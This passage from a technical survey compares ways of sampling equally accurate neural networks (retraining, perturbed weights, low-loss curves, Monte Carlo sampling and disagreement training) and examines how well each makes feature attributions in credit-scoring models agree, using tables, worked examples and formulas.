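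*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports a similar result for networks pretrained to make predictions for a new table of data without further training. On tables of the sizes used in pretraining, deep ensembles improved a log-probability score by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member. Two samplers that explored the basin around each member recovered less of the avoidable error than the ensembles did. A third method, which learns the size of the noise during training, gained 0.2% to 2.5%, with smaller gains in larger networks.

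Sharing most of the weights can remove nearly all the diversity. All members of a BatchEnsemble use the same weight matrices, but each rescales the inputs and outputs of every layer differently. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports almost no disagreement among four members of a small digit classifier, whether the images were ordinary, shifted or from another dataset, while the members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially. DIVERSE also rescales units, but it searches explicitly for disagreement and finds it within minutes.

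### A check against long-run Monte Carlo sampling

All these comparisons use retraining as the standard, so they cannot show what retraining misses. Another standard is the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weight settings that combines how well each setting fits the data with a prior assumption about which weights are likely. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as a particle sliding over the loss surface. With enough steps, this method is guaranteed to sample the posterior correctly.

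For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 gradient computations over the whole training set. The full experiment ran three separate sampling chains on 512 TPUs and took the equivalent of over 60 million epochs, enough to train 300,000 networks for 200 epochs each. The table compares each method's averaged predictions with those of the Monte Carlo samples.

| Method | Same label (%) | Total variation distance |
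|---|---|---|
| One Monte Carlo chain against the other two | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| Cyclical gradient sampler | 92.7 | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Learned Gaussian noise on each weight | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| Single network | 85.5 | 0.190 |

By either measure, the deep ensemble closes about two thirds of the gap between a single network and another Monte Carlo chain. On corrupted images, it closes about half of the gap in labels. The ensemble does not reproduce the posterior, but it is clearly closer to it than Gaussian noise around one solution is.

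The table measures averaged predictions, which can be similar for two methods even when one produces more varied networks than the other. The cyclical sampler comes closest to the posterior in the table, but when Fort and colleagues tested the same kind of sampler, networks from different cycles were less diverse than independently trained ones.

The posterior weights networks by their fit, the prior and how much of weight space they occupy, whereas retraining produces them as often as the training procedure reaches them. The posterior is therefore not simply a better version of the underspecification set. The Monte Carlo ensemble was more accurate than the deep ensemble on ordinary images (89.6% against 88.5%), but less accurate on corrupted ones (70.9% against 77.0%). Retraining is the right way to find out what another seed would have predicted, even if the result is far from the posterior.

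A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, yet for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the variation within one chain was nearly as large as across all the chains. Izmailov and colleagues infer that connected regions of weight space contain very diverse functions. This result and the line experiments both suggest that low-compute samplers miss diversity mainly because they fail to find it within a region, rather than because the region lacks it. However, the chains did not mix fully in weight space, and Jordahn and colleagues note that later work casts doubt on whether they explore the whole posterior.

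### Costs and diversity side by side

In the table, a run means training one network from scratch, and $M$ is the number of networks wanted. The studies used different data and measures, so the entries in the last column are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Training cost | Inference cost | Diversity found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent retraining | $M$ runs | $M$ networks | Highest in most direct comparisons; 20% of CIFAR-100 labels differ |
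| Branching after shared early training | 17% less than retraining for five networks on CIFAR-100 | $M$ networks | About half the gain from averaging on CIFAR-100 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | One run for 6 to 22 networks | All saved networks | 15% of CIFAR-100 labels differ |
| Trained line | About one run | Two networks | Ensemble accuracy close to an independent pair |
| Simplexes around trained networks | $M$ runs plus about 10% for triangles on CIFAR-10 | 25 networks | Better ensemble accuracy than $M$ networks alone |
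| Random directions or Gaussian noise | One run | One network per sample | 9% to 40% of the divergence of retrained networks on SVHN |
| BatchEnsemble | One run, often longer than usual | $M$ passes, but little extra memory | Almost none on handwritten digits |
| DIVERSE | One run plus a search of minutes | One network per model kept | Usually less than retraining |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Over 60 million epochs | 720 networks | One chain varies nearly as much as several |

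## Using sampled models to make attributions agree

A lender that retrains its model with a new seed may start giving the same applicants different reasons for its decisions. Ley and colleagues wanted to prevent this by deploying an ensemble, and they used perturbed weights and low-loss paths so that the lender could train fewer networks.

Averaging the outputs of several networks makes attributions more stable. The input gradient of an ensemble is the mean of its members' gradients, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Exact Shapley values average in the same way. If the members come from independent seeds, the variance of each feature's score is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of networks, so two large ensembles agree more than two single networks do. A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the average over all seeds. *Measuring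 consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out the same sampling error for predictions.

### A thousand networks and fifty ensembles

The study used five financial datasets. HELOC and German Credit concern credit risk, Default Credit and Give Me Some Credit concern missed payments, and Adult Income concerns whether a person earns more than $50,000. On each dataset, Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks that differed only in their initial weights, then discarded those whose accuracy was more than 1% below the average. They did not use dropout or weight decay, which might have reduced the variation they wanted to study. Apicella and colleagues later found that, on tabular data, the initial weights are generally the main source of variation in both attributions and predictions.

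They compared four kinds of ensemble:

- A plain ensemble averages the outputs of the trained networks.
- A perturbed ensemble makes 50 copies of each network (100 on HELOC), adds Gaussian noise to the weights or biases of the first layer, and averages all the copies.
- A connected ensemble divides the networks into pairs, joins each pair by a Bezier curve, and averages networks sampled from the curves.
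- A combined ensemble samples networks from the curves and perturbs each of them.

They set the noise separately for each dataset, choosing the level that gave the most agreement without lowering test accuracy by more than 1%.

To save compute, the team trained the curve and both endpoints together from scratch instead of fitting a curve between finished networks. This took about as much compute as training two networks. The procedure resembles the trained lines of Wortsman and colleagues more than the original curve fitting, and its endpoints are not quite networks that ordinary training would produce. On Default Credit, however, the curves started close in weight space to the networks trained normally from the same seeds. Curves fitted between fixed endpoints improved agreement by a similar amount, so joint training probably doesn't explain the results.

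For each ensemble size, Ley and colleagues drew 50 ensembles that shared no trained networks and compared all 1,225 pairs. Their attribution methods were the plain input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks).

### How much agreement improved

The table shows the average top-5 signed-set agreement for ensembles built from four trained networks. The first number in each cell is for SmoothGrad and the second is for DeepSHAP.

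| Dataset (input features) | Single network | Plain | Perturbed | Connected | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (23) | 0.06 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| German Credit (70) | 0.01 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.12 / 0.32 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.17 / 0.27 |
| Adult Income (6) | 0.29 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.81 |
| Default Credit (90) | 0.00 / 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.58 | 0.11 / 0.58 |
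| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.62 |

The improvement was largest on HELOC. With SmoothGrad, two single networks gave an applicant the same five features with the same signs 6% of the time, compared with 25% for two plain ensembles and 55% for two combined ones. With input gradients, a combined ensemble needed two trained networks to reach about 40% agreement on HELOC, while a plain ensemble needed 12. On Adult Income, a combined ensemble reached 60% agreement with four trained networks instead of the 20 a plain ensemble needed. Combined ensembles generally had about the same test accuracy as plain ones.

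Elsewhere the gains are smaller, and a lot of disagreement remains. On Default Credit with SmoothGrad, two combined ensembles still gave different top-5 sets 89% of the time. The signs of all the features matched in 26% of comparisons between combined ensembles on HELOC with SmoothGrad, and in practically none on German Credit with any method.

Sampling from curves sometimes reduced agreement. On German Credit with DeepSHAP, connected ensembles had an agreement of 0.22, compared with 0.27 for plain ones, and adding noise only raised this to 0.27. Connected ensembles were also slightly worse on Give Me Some Credit (0.58 against 0.60). Ley and colleagues explain the German Credit result by the unpredictability of particular attribution methods. Overfitting is another possible explanation. The German Credit networks were 93% accurate on their 799 training examples but only 73% accurate on test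 data, and a curve fitted to so few examples may pass through networks that match the training labels in erratic ways.

### Why noise in the first layer helps

Noise helped mainly when Ley and colleagues added it to the first layer. On HELOC, averaging 20 copies of a single network, each with noise added to its first-layer biases, raised sign agreement from about 0.62 to 0.74, with almost no change in accuracy. Noise in later layers brought no significant gain on HELOC, Default Credit or Give Me Some Credit.

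A single ReLU unit shows how the noise works. Its output is $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ with $z = w^\top x + b$, so its slope is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. If one adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the bias and averages over the noise, the slope becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{z + \sigma\varepsilon > 0\}\big] = \Phi(z/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that for a given applicant, $z$ is 0.1 in one network and −0.1 in another. Without noise, the slopes are 1 and 0, so the unit contributes fully to one network's gradient and nothing to the other's. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the slopes are 0.69 and 0.31. The two gradients are now more alike, although the averaging used no information about what other seeds produce.

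Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proved a closely related result for input noise. For one ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over a suitable noise distribution gives exactly the gradient of softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Input noise reaches $z$ through the first layer's weights, so it has much the same effect as noise in the first layer's biases. Later layers probably matter less because noise in the first layer varies the input to every later unit and so smooths their thresholds too, whereas noise in a later layer leaves the first layer's thresholds sharp.

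Agreement kept rising with more noise even after accuracy had begun to fall. In the example, $\sigma = 2$ gives slopes of 0.52 and 0.48. The two networks then agree almost perfectly about this unit, but its slope hardly depends on which side of the threshold the applicant is on.

Weight noise can improve attributions even when the aim is to explain only one trained network. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) averaged attributions over noisy copies of a single image classifier. In a test with handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, this placed more of the attribution on the digit (a score of 0.83 instead of 0.73). It also reduced the attributions' sensitivity to small changes in the image from 0.076 to 0.022. Bykov and colleagues recommend enough noise to remove about 5% of the network's accuracy above chance, which may be more than a strict Rashomon tolerance allows.

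### Agreement and coverage

The results of Ley and colleagues do not show that their samples span the underspecification set, because smoothing alone makes attributions agree. Agreement between ensembles could rise because each ensemble contains the range of attributions that other seeds produce, or because averaging has removed the differences. For example, a method that gave every applicant the same five features, whatever the network, would produce perfect agreement without covering the set.

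Removal is the more likely explanation for perturbed ensembles. Ley and colleagues describe perturbation as "shrinking" the underspecification set to models with less varied gradients. They say the curves traverse the set more extensively, which is plausible given what other studies found about predictions along such curves, but agreement between ensembles cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require comparing the individual networks on a curve with retrained networks that were not used to fit it, before any averaging.

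Ensembles can also agree on an attribution that a minority of their networks contradict. Suppose 90% of seeds yield a network that gives an applicant's income a score of +1, and the other 10% yield one that gives it −1. The average score over many networks is 0.8, and the chance that an ensemble of 20 has a negative average is less than one in a million. Practically every such ensemble would therefore show income counting in her favor. But a lender that deployed a single network would have a one in ten chance of getting one in which income counted against her.

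*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports that when only the seed of a deep network changed, most of the trained networks agreed on the direction of an effect but a few reversed it, and no setting of the training pipeline predicted which ones would. Boosted trees trained on the same data gave a single concentrated explanation across seeds. An averaged attribution could look equally stable in both cases.

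Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a measure of spread with any averaged attribution, such as its standard deviation across models or how often each feature reaches the top $k$. In the income example, reporting a standard deviation of 0.6 with the average of 0.8 would at least show the applicant that the networks differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a reliability score for each input, based on how consistent attributions are across models that make the same predictions. Both keep some of the information that averaging discards, but a spread estimated from perturbed copies of one network would probably be too small.

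### Which model an averaged attribution describes

If the lender uses the ensemble to make its decisions, the averaged gradient correctly describes the model that made the decision. Ley and colleagues propose this, and it is an advantage over smoothing the explanation alone. But if the lender decides with one network and averages only the attributions, the average may not describe that network. The network might reject an applicant largely because of her debts while the average attribution ranks income first, so she could raise her income and be rejected again.

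Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this conflict is unavoidable whenever retraining can reverse the order of two features. In that case, no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking follows the scores in the model it describes, a stable ranking is the same for every retrained model, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose income ranks above debt in one model and below it in another. A complete and stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof applies to any attribution method. Strongly correlated features make the problem more likely.

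Their remedy, DASH, averages the absolute Shapley values of independently trained models and reports a tie when the average does not separate two features. On synthetic data with correlated features, retraining reversed the order of two features in 16–19% of comparisons with single models, but in only 3–4% with averages over 25 models. The companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), trains 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, but notes that averaging over seeds already implements the core of the method.

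DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, and its rankings describe which features models trained on these data tend to rely on. When someone needs to know how the deployed model works, Caraker and colleagues recommend also reporting that model's own attribution values, with a warning that they are unstable. DASH also averages magnitudes over many people, so its results don't show whether a feature counted for or against a particular applicant.

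Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure what smoothing changes when the original network still makes the decisions. They define the explanation gap between a network $f$ and its smoothed version $\tilde f$ as

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\big\|^2\, dx$$

over the data. The smoothed version is usually only implicit, so in practice they measure how much fine-grained variation disappears from the attribution maps. For a small ReLU network trained on photographs, SmoothGrad lowered their measure of this variation by 27%. A network trained with a smooth activation function had only about half as much variation to begin with, and SmoothGrad lowered it by less than 3%. A lender might therefore get smooth attributions from the deployed network itself, though one would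 still have to test whether such networks agree more across seeds.

### The cost at prediction time

Perturbed ensembles reduce training but increase the computation needed for every later prediction. Ley and colleagues give the example of 10 trained networks with 50 noisy copies each, which means running 500 networks for every applicant. This is practical for their HELOC networks, which have only about 12,000 weights, but networks that small are also quick to train, so a lender could train 12 of them instead of two. With a large network, avoiding ten training runs would save substantial money, but running hundreds of copies for every decision could soon cost more than that.

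Ley and colleagues suggest reducing the computation an ensemble needs by training one network to imitate it, or by averaging the networks' weights after matching the order of their units. The smoothing result suggests another option, which is to replace every ReLU with softplus when computing attributions. Dombrowski and colleagues did this and got maps that looked similar to SmoothGrad's from one forward and one backward pass. This might give much of the benefit of first-layer noise with far less computation. However, if the lender kept the ReLU network for its decisions, the attributions would again describe a slightly different function.

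### Abstaining when models disagree

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, also train several networks with different seeds, but let the ensemble abstain. For each input, the networks vote on the label, and a statistical test checks whether the winner's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. The ensemble returns the winning label if the $p$-value is at most 0.05 and abstains otherwise. For any input, there is at most a 5% probability that it returns a label other than the one predicted most often across all possible seeds.

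The test is strict with few networks. For a yes-or-no decision, even a unanimous vote of five has a $p$-value of 0.0625, so an ensemble of five always abstains. With ten networks, a 9–1 vote passes ($p = 0.02$) and an 8–2 vote does not ($p = 0.11$).

In experiments on seven datasets, no two selective ensembles of ten networks gave the same person or image conflicting labels. For 57% of the applicants in German Credit, at least two of 24 single networks disagreed. The ensembles of ten abstained on 3% to 6% of cases in the other datasets and on 29% of German Credit applicants. With 20 networks, the German Credit rate fell to about 17%. An applicant's treatment can still depend on the random seeds, because one ensemble may abstain where another decides.

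Voting on labels does not ensure that attributions agree. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can predict the same label everywhere and have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. They construct the second classifier from an arbitrary bounded function. In each region where the first classifier's label is constant, they add a constant to the function so that its sign matches that label. This leaves the function's gradient unchanged except in a thin zone around the decision boundary. In their experiments, averaging still made attributions more similar, and abstaining helped further mainly where it excluded many people, as on German Credit.

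Their experiments include a comparison of different applicants within the same network, a baseline that would also help in judging the results of Ley and colleagues. On German Credit, two single networks shared on average 27% of the top five features for the same applicant. Two different applicants in the same network shared 20%, so the attributions had little to do with the individual. Smoothing brings a network closer to a linear function, whose gradient is the same for every applicant. Some of the agreement between perturbed ensembles may therefore come from attributions becoming more similar across all applicants, and comparing different applicants within the same ensemble would show how much.

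One could also apply the voting test to each feature's sign and report only the signs that pass. This would stop an ensemble from presenting a nearly even split as a reason, but with a hundred networks, a feature that counts against the applicant in ten of them would easily pass and be reported as favorable. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) includes minority explanations by grouping equally good models according to their explanations and building an ensemble with members from every group. Choosing these members by optimization made the ensemble's Shapley values much less variable than choosing them at random. Such an ensemble includes explanations that a few random seeds might miss, but an applicant would learn of them only if the lender reported the groups separately.

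## When a sample covers the explanations that matter

A hundred retrained networks may be enough to estimate how often another seed would have changed the decision on an applicant, yet they may include none of the equally good models that would have given her the opposite reason. The sample needed depends on four choices: the set of models to sample from, the quantity to compare across them, whether it matters how often its values occur or how extreme they get, and the inputs to compare it on.

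The set may include only the models that another seed would produce, or every model within a tolerance. The tolerance can apply to metrics other than the loss. Ganesh and colleagues place two models in the same Rashomon set only if they are close on every metric the developer lists, which could include fairness or accuracy on data from a new hospital. Each added metric removes models from the set, so a developer with a good stress test can include it as a metric to rule out bad models in advance.

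Whether a sample of models covers the explanations that matter depends on the quantity being compared, whether the goal is to estimate its frequencies or its extremes, and the inputs used. The quantity may be a prediction, an attribution or a mechanism, and a sample that covers one can miss another. Estimating frequencies requires sampling models in the proportions in which training produces them, while finding an extreme requires only one model that reaches it, however rare that model is. The inputs must be ones on which the models can differ. For example, photographs of cows in meadows cannot distinguish a classifier that recognizes cows from one that recognizes grass, because the two agree on all of them.

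The table matches these choices to four practical questions.

| Question | Set | Quantity | Frequency or extremes | Inputs | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely was another seed to reject this applicant? | Seed only | Prediction | Frequency | This applicant | Independent retraining |
| Whose decisions will change when a lender replaces its credit model? | Models trained on updated data | Prediction | Frequency | All current applicants | Retraining on varied data |
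| Do the data settle whether income counts in her favor? | All within tolerance | Attribution | Extremes | This applicant | Steered search |
| Do the training data allow a hidden shortcut? | All within tolerance | Mechanism | Extremes | Inputs on which the cues conflict | Training for disagreement, and stress tests |

### Replacing a credit model

Predictive churn is the share of people whose prediction changes when a new model replaces an old one. Accuracy alone does not determine it. If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn on a yes-or-no decision can range from 1% to 19%.

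Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, tested whether they could identify the people whose predictions would change before a model was updated. They flagged every test case on which networks from repeated random training runs disagreed, then compared these cases with the predictions that changed after an update. On a credit dataset, the flagged cases included 85% of the changed predictions when the update added the last 5% of the data, but only 47% when it doubled the data. On two other datasets, the shares were 73% and 78% for the small update, and 58% and 68% for the large one.

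Even 47% is far better than chance, because the networks disagreed on only about 5% of the credit cases. But a lender that expects a lot of new data and varies only the seed would miss about half of the affected applicants. Retraining on random subsets of the old data would probably approximate the real change better.

### A coefficient whose sign can flip

In a linear model one can calculate exactly what each method misses. Brunet and colleagues analyze how far a coefficient can move within a tolerance, and show that correlation between features widens the range. Take the model $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Moving the coefficients by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ from their best values raises the mean squared error by

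$$\delta_1^2 + 2\rho\,\delta_1\delta_2 + \delta_2^2$$

For a given $\delta_1$, this increase is smallest when the second coefficient compensates with $\delta_2 = -\rho\,\delta_1$, which leaves $(1-\rho^2)\,\delta_1^2$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the first coefficient can therefore lie anywhere in

$$\theta_1^* \pm \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose the correlation between the features is 0.95, the best first coefficient is 0.2, and the tolerance is 0.01. The first coefficient can then range from −0.12 to 0.52, so its sign can change. If the features are uncorrelated, the range is 0.1 to 0.3, so the sign stays positive. With the average applicant as the reference, the Shapley value of the first feature is $\theta_1x_1$, which changes sign with the coefficient. For an applicant with an above-average value, the feature can therefore raise her score under one model and lower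 it under another.

The table shows how often each method finds a negative coefficient. Both kinds of noise raise the error by 0.005 on average, and about 85% of their draws stay within the tolerance.

| Method | Negative coefficient | Negative and within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a new seed | Never | Never |
| Equal noise on both coefficients, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 3 in 100,000 draws | 2 in 10 million draws |
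| Noise shaped by the curvature | 11% of draws | 6% of draws |
| Steered search | In one step | In one step |

Retraining to convergence returns 0.2 for every seed because the loss has a single lowest point. Equal noise has to move the first coefficient by four standard deviations while raising the second by more than 0.11 to keep the error within the tolerance. Shaped noise, as in the Laplace approximation, moves the coefficients in opposite directions most of the time. It does well here because there are only two coefficients, but in a network with a million weights it would rarely go far in the one direction that matters. Steered search goes directly to the edge of the range by lowering the first coefficient by 0.32 and raising the second by 0.30.

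A flip that no seed produces can still be common when the data change. If the true first coefficient is 0.2 and the outcome has a noise variance of 1, refitting the model to a new sample of 100 people gives a negative coefficient about 27% of the time. With 1,000 people, this falls to about 2%. An applicant who asks about the next version of the model therefore can't rely on the agreement between seeds.

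A neural network's loss has no single lowest point, so training from different seeds produces different attributions. The example is extreme, but it shows that agreement between seeds is not evidence that the data determine the explanation.

### How many runs a rare solution needs

If a fraction $p$ of training runs leads to some solution, $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a solution that arises in 5% of runs, the probability that 20 runs all miss it is $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36. Reducing this probability to below 5% takes 59 runs. In general, about $3/p$ runs are needed for a 95% chance of finding the solution at least once. For the bag-of-words strategy, which 12 of 100 text classifiers used, the exact number is 24.

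The same formula limits what one can conclude when no run in the sample disagrees with the others. If a feature has the same sign in all ten runs, the opposite sign could still occur in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence.

Perturbed copies and points on a path do not count as independent runs. Suppose a lender trains 20 networks and makes 50 perturbed copies of each. With $n = 1{,}000$, the formula gives a near-zero chance of missing a solution that arises in 5% of runs. But if the copies keep the mechanism of the network they came from, the chance is still 0.36, the same as for the 20 networks alone.

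Estimates of frequency have the same problem. If $k$ networks each have $m$ copies, and the correlation between copies of the same network is $r$, the average over all of them is about as precise as an average over

$$\frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent models. With 20 networks, 50 copies each and a correlation of 0.8, the thousand models are worth about 25. The copies also come from a slightly different population than retrained networks do, and making more of them does not correct that.

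Perturbed copies can still help when the question is about extremes, such as whether any model that passes the loss check reverses an attribution. One copy that does so proves that such a model exists, but finding none among a thousand copies is only weak evidence that there are none.

### Solutions that retraining avoids

More training runs do not help find a solution that training almost never reaches. Gradient-based training tends to use the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore others that predict it equally well, which researchers call simplicity bias. Here a feature is simple if a decision boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes using that feature.

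*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case. The data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature's values reduced the networks' ability to separate the classes to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex features had no effect. Networks trained on such datasets with the simple feature removed learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the networks were capable of learning them.

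Such demonstrations use artificial data because the word "feature" has no general definition. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. It is less clear how strongly the bias affects a credit model, since real features rarely predict the outcome perfectly.

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks trained with different seeds escape the simplicity bias. They joined four small pictures into one image: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In the training data, each picture alone was enough to predict which of two classes the image belonged to. To find out which picture a network used, they evaluated it on four test sets, each of which kept one picture predictive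 and randomized the other three.

The experiment trained 32 networks with different seeds in each of five repetitions, and every network relied on the digit alone. By the formula above, if any seeds produce networks that don't rely on the digit alone, they probably make up less than 2% of all seeds.

The team then trained 32 networks together with an added penalty:

$$\sum_i L(f_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \nabla f_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla f_j(x_k)$$

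The first term is the ordinary loss of each network. The second is large when two networks' input gradients, each computed from the network's highest class score, point the same way at the training examples $x_k$. Since the input gradient is an attribution, the method directly rewards networks for having different attributions. The table shows the test accuracy, in percent, of the best network for each picture. Random guessing gives 50%.

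| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one picture informative in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 with different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 trained to differ | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 trained to differ | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 trained to differ | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

The first row shows roughly what this kind of network can achieve with each picture. Networks trained to differ come fairly close to that level, and each usually specializes in one picture. Choosing the best network for each test set requires the test labels, so the figures show what the collection contains, not what a developer could pick without further information.

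The gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. In a test that changed the usual background of an activity, the best of 64 networks scored 64.9% with different seeds and 67.1% with the penalty.

### Training models to disagree

Other methods compare predictions instead of gradients. They need a second, unlabeled set of inputs in which the possible cues no longer occur together.

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, trains one model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model to fit the same labeled data while disagreeing with the first on the unlabeled inputs. For a yes-or-no label, the added penalty on each unlabeled input is

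$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to "yes". If both give 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives 0.1 instead, it is 0.20.

In one experiment, each digit class had its own color in the training data, so a network could classify images by either color or shape. On test images with random colors, an ordinary network was 12.3% accurate, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The better of two D-BAT models was 90.2% accurate, so it had evidently learned the shapes.

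The method can fail if the unlabeled inputs are easy to tell apart from the training data. The second model can then disagree with the first without learning another feature, by using the same cue and reversing its predictions on the unlabeled inputs.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which trains several output layers on one shared network. It makes their predictions on the unlabeled inputs statistically independent rather than opposite, because two layers that always give opposite answers rely on the same features. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the layers differ most, and the method keeps the layer that gets the most right.

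Lee and colleagues tested coverage directly in a problem with two input features, where the training data did not determine the direction of the decision boundary. Together, 20 linear output layers spanned the boundaries consistent with the data. In a version with three features, independently trained models all used a similar mix of the features.

They also trained models on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Each method used two models or output layers.

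| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained models | 34.8 |
| The same, keeping the better one after labeling | 36.0 |
| DivDis | 82.4 |

Labels hardly helped when the two models were trained independently, because neither had learned to recognize the birds well enough regardless of background. Selecting among sampled models works only if the sample includes a suitable one.

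### How reliable training for disagreement is

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that these methods depend heavily on the unlabeled inputs. D-BAT worked best when the misleading cue pointed to the wrong class in every unlabeled input, since the two rules then always conflict. DivDis worked best when the cue and the correct label were unrelated. Outside these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

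Performance also depended on the network. Switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered it by up to 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets tested. On the bird photographs, DivDis reached only about 50% with the second-best combination. Increasing the number of models from two to five did not help either method.

Teney and colleagues did find more features with more models, but they used gradients and data with four separate cues, so the studies do not contradict each other. Together, they suggest that the number of models is not enough to rely on by itself.

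Diversity alone does not ensure that a sample includes a useful rule. A flexible network can fit the training data and give any labels at all to other inputs, so 100 yes-or-no cases have $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for $n$ such cases, there can be $2n-1$ models that each disagree with every other on at least half of the cases, while none is more accurate than guessing. In practice, D-BAT and DivDis still find models of a kind that the network learns easily. This keeps the search manageable, but it also means the search misses some rules that are harder for the network to learn.

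If training for disagreement finds a second rule, the training data fit more than one. If it finds none, the unlabeled inputs or the architecture may be the reason, so it makes sense to vary both before concluding that there is no shortcut.

### Models that no training run would produce

A common worry about steered search is that it finds models nobody would deploy. Hsu and Calmon point out that a flexible class can contain a model that makes an exception for one person and is otherwise unchanged. An applicant may reasonably say she does not care about a network that someone had to construct to reject her.

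This objection is decisive for questions about frequency, because an estimate that treats steered models as typical would exaggerate the arbitrariness of the decision.

The objection has less force when the question is what the evidence supports. If a lender claims the data show that higher income helps an applicant, one acceptable model in which higher income hurts is a counterexample, however that model was found. The objection also fails when someone may have chosen the weights deliberately. A lender that wanted to hide its use of gender could look for weights that do so instead of relying on a random seed to produce them.

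Saying that no training run would produce a certain model also often means only that no run with the same recipe would. Brunet and colleagues found many more contradictory attributions among models trained with different hyperparameters than among models trained with different seeds, and all of these models came from ordinary training. Another lender with the same data could easily use one of those hyperparameter configurations.

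Between these cases, two checks help judge whether a steered model deserves attention. The first is whether its attribution also changes for similar applicants. If it changes for only one person, the model has probably learned an exception for her instead of another rule. The second is to continue ordinary training from the steered weights. If the attribution quickly returns to its original value, the training procedure favors the original solution. If the change persists, as it did in the altered networks in Huang and colleagues' memory task, training can at least maintain the alternative.

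### The Rashomon ridge

The "Rashomon ridge" proposal of 2022 is to follow low-loss paths from a trained network to one that is just as accurate but easier to interpret, for instance because some of its units no longer do anything and can be removed. This could work from any trained network if, as its proponents suspect, all the best weight settings of a sufficiently large network form one connected ridge.

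The main objection is that two best solutions need not be connected. In the two-unit network for $|x|$, for example, every path between the two orderings of the units crosses a loss barrier. The proposal therefore depends on what "sufficiently large" means, and a definition strong enough to guarantee a ridge may require networks much larger than their task. Critics doubt that the systems that matter most will meet this requirement, because the world those systems have to model is larger than the systems themselves.

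Defenders reply that a little spare capacity can be enough, as a third unit is in that network. The proposal also builds on the curves that Garipov and colleagues found between independently trained networks. Those curves support it, although they keep the loss low rather than at its minimum.

However, connecting networks would not by itself produce an interpretable model. One can connect any two networks by placing both inside a larger one, with a switch that selects which of them gives the answer. The network not in use can change freely, which creates a path between the two solutions. But none of the models on that path is easier to understand.

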